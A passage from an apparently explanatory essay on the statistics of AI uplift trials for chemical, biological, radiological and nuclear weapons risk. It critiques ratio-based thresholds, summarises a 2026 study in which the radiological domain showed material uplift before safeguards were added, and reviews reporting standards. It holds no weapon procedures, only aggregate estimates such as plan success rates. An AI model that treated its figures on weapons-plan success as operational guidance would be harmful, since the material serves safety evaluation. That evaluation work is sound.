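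Requiring proof of safety will delay some harmless models, which could do more harm than good when a product's risks are modest. But where the possible harm is catastrophic, a missed danger is much worse than a delay. Requiring developers to prove low uplift also gives them a reason to recruit more people for their trials, while clearing a model on any non-significant result gives them a reason to recruit fewer. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

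The worst option is to compare the estimated ratio with the threshold and ignore its uncertainty. In the running example, a ratio of 2.4 would put the model below the threshold, but if two control scores had each been 20 points lower, the control mean would have fallen to 21 and the ratio would have risen to 2.86.

### Plan scores are not chances of success

The argument for a multiplier is about the chance of success, but most trials of weapons risk measure the quality of written plans. Doubling a plan's score doesn't necessarily double its chance of working. Suppose that a plan works only if its score reaches some minimum, and that scores in the running example are normally distributed.

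| Score needed for success | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 98% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 23% | 84% | 3.7 |
| 60 | 4.0% | 50% | 12 |
| 80 | 0.3% | 16% | 53 |

The ratio of average scores is 2.4 in every row. The ratio of success rates could be lower or many times higher, and its highest values depend on the far tails of the score distribution, which researchers cannot estimate from ten people per arm. If every plan contains the same fatal mistake, nobody succeeds in either arm and the ratio of success rates is undefined. Researchers therefore cannot apply a success-rate threshold of 2.8 to scores unless they know how scores relate to success rates.

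Asking experts to estimate each plan's chance of success gets closer to the right quantity, but their estimates can differ widely. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), technical and operational experts graded plans separately. For AI-assisted biological plans, the technical experts gave an average chance of 7% that the weapon would be delivered, and the operational experts gave 25%.

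### A threshold based on differences

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, avoid multipliers altogether. Their study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and tests a model that had not yet been released. They invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and chose participants with limited education in the relevant science. The final sample was 527 by the paper's count, although the group sizes it lists add up to 531. There were three groups:

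- The crossover group wrote a plan with ordinary internet search on the first day, then revised it with the model on the second.
- The control-only group wrote a plan with internet search on the first day and did not return.
- The treatment-only group wrote a plan with the model on the first day and did not return.

The design separates two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch. The researchers estimated it by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. This gave them about twice as many control plans as AI plans, which made the baseline less noisy. Revisionist uplift is the model's help in improving an existing plan. They estimated it by comparing the crossover group's first-day and second-day plans.

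Between four and six expert ratings went into each plan's scores, and the experts did not know which plans had AI help. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales, and its likelihood of success from 0 to 100%. They also rated the whole plan's chances. Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" if at least one measure meets two conditions for both kinds of uplift:

1. The difference is significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple comparisons.
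2. The increase is at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

They found uplift overall only if the AI-assisted plans or conversations also contained enough expert-level instruction, contained enough technical instruction, and had high enough estimated chances of success.

| Domain | Crossover | Control only | Treatment only | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chances of success |
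|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | No | 69% | Above one of two thresholds |
| Biological | 45 | 45 | 49 | No | 19% | Below both |
| Radiological | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes | 68% | Above both |
| Nuclear | 45 | 44 | 46 | No | 26% | Below the only one |

All four domains passed both the 10% threshold for expert-level instruction and the threshold for technical instruction, so neither criterion distinguished between them. Only the radiological domain showed material uplift, particularly in the technical quality of plans written from scratch. In at least one domain, generative and revisionist uplift were significant in opposite directions, which a study measuring only one of them would have missed.

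Using a difference removes the noisy denominator, and setting a minimum increase prevents a trivial but significant effect from counting. However, the rule still tests whether the increase is above zero, not whether it is above 10 points. In the radiological domain, the generative comparison had 35 plans with AI and 85 without. If scores had a standard deviation of 20, an observed increase of 10 points would have a 95% interval from about 2 to 18. If the true increase were exactly 10 points, the observed increase would be below 10 about half the time. A finding of "no material uplift" in the other three domains therefore does not establish that the true uplift there was below 10 points.

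A fixed minimum increase in percentage points also works badly for rare outcomes. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average chance of 2.6% of causing mass casualties, so the increase over the control plans could not have reached 10 points. If the control plans had averaged 0.5%, the estimated chance would have been about five times as high with AI assistance, but the increase would still have been too small to count. A rule could deal with this by setting a smaller minimum increase for measures whose values are all low.

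The revisionist comparison has a more basic weakness, because it uses change scores without a control group. The gain includes any improvement the crossover group would have made in four more hours with internet search alone. Bringing the control-only group back for a second day would have measured that improvement.

The thresholds for the chance of success do not measure uplift either, since they compare AI-assisted plans with the record of past attempts, not with the control plans. Some of those records are small. The radiological threshold of 7% for delivery comes from 3 of 42 known plots, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 19.5%. The experts' average estimate of 23% is above that range, but experts who rate every plan generously could produce the same result. Having them rate the control plans too would show whether they were generous to every plan.

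After the study, Amazon added safeguards for the radiological domain, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test. This is encouraging, but regression to the mean would also tend to lower the result, since researchers singled out the domain because its first result was high. The paper's summary describes that first result as only slightly above the threshold. Retesting the original model alongside the safeguarded one would separate the effect of the safeguards from regression to the mean.

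### What reporting standards ask for

The 28 criteria in STREAM's main checklist cover tests of AI models on their own, not uplift trials, but several would still improve threshold decisions. Under the checklist, developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, why they chose those scores, and whether they chose them before testing. They should also report average results with a measure of uncertainty, describe any human baseline, and state what evidence would overturn their conclusion. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally recommend reporting how researchers recruited participants, what AI training participants had, how the study prevented unauthorised AI use, and what effects the sample was large enough to detect.

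*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more specific statistical advice. Its 33 guidelines include choosing one primary outcome and a threshold for practical importance before the trial begins. Researchers should report every effect in its original units and in standardised form, with 95% confidence intervals and exact *P* values. They should also publish each arm's mean, standard deviation and size, which readers can use to calculate *A* − *kC* and test any multiplier, including one not considered in the original analysis.

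The guidelines do not cover when to prefer a ratio to a difference, or how to handle a noisy denominator. A paper could follow them and still report "2.4 times" as its main result with a symmetric interval from the plain delta method. STREAM's summary checklist includes reporting uncertainty but does not specify a scale or method. Neither document's checklist has an item for disclosing that several ratios share one control arm.

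The guidelines' significance standard also fits some threshold decisions poorly. They recommend a *P* value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. This is sensible for claims that AI raises productivity, but in a safety test where someone must show that uplift is too high, a stricter standard makes dangerous models easier to miss. With ten people per arm, lowering the one-sided significance level from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the chance of showing that a true ratio of 3.6 exceeds 2.8 from 28% to about 7%. When the developer must instead show that uplift is low, the stricter level makes the test more cautious. The guidelines ask authors to state whether a trial is meant to show that one condition is better, that it is not worse, or that the two are equivalent. For a threshold test, authors could also state the multiplier,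 which side has to prove its case, and what decision will follow if the result is unclear.
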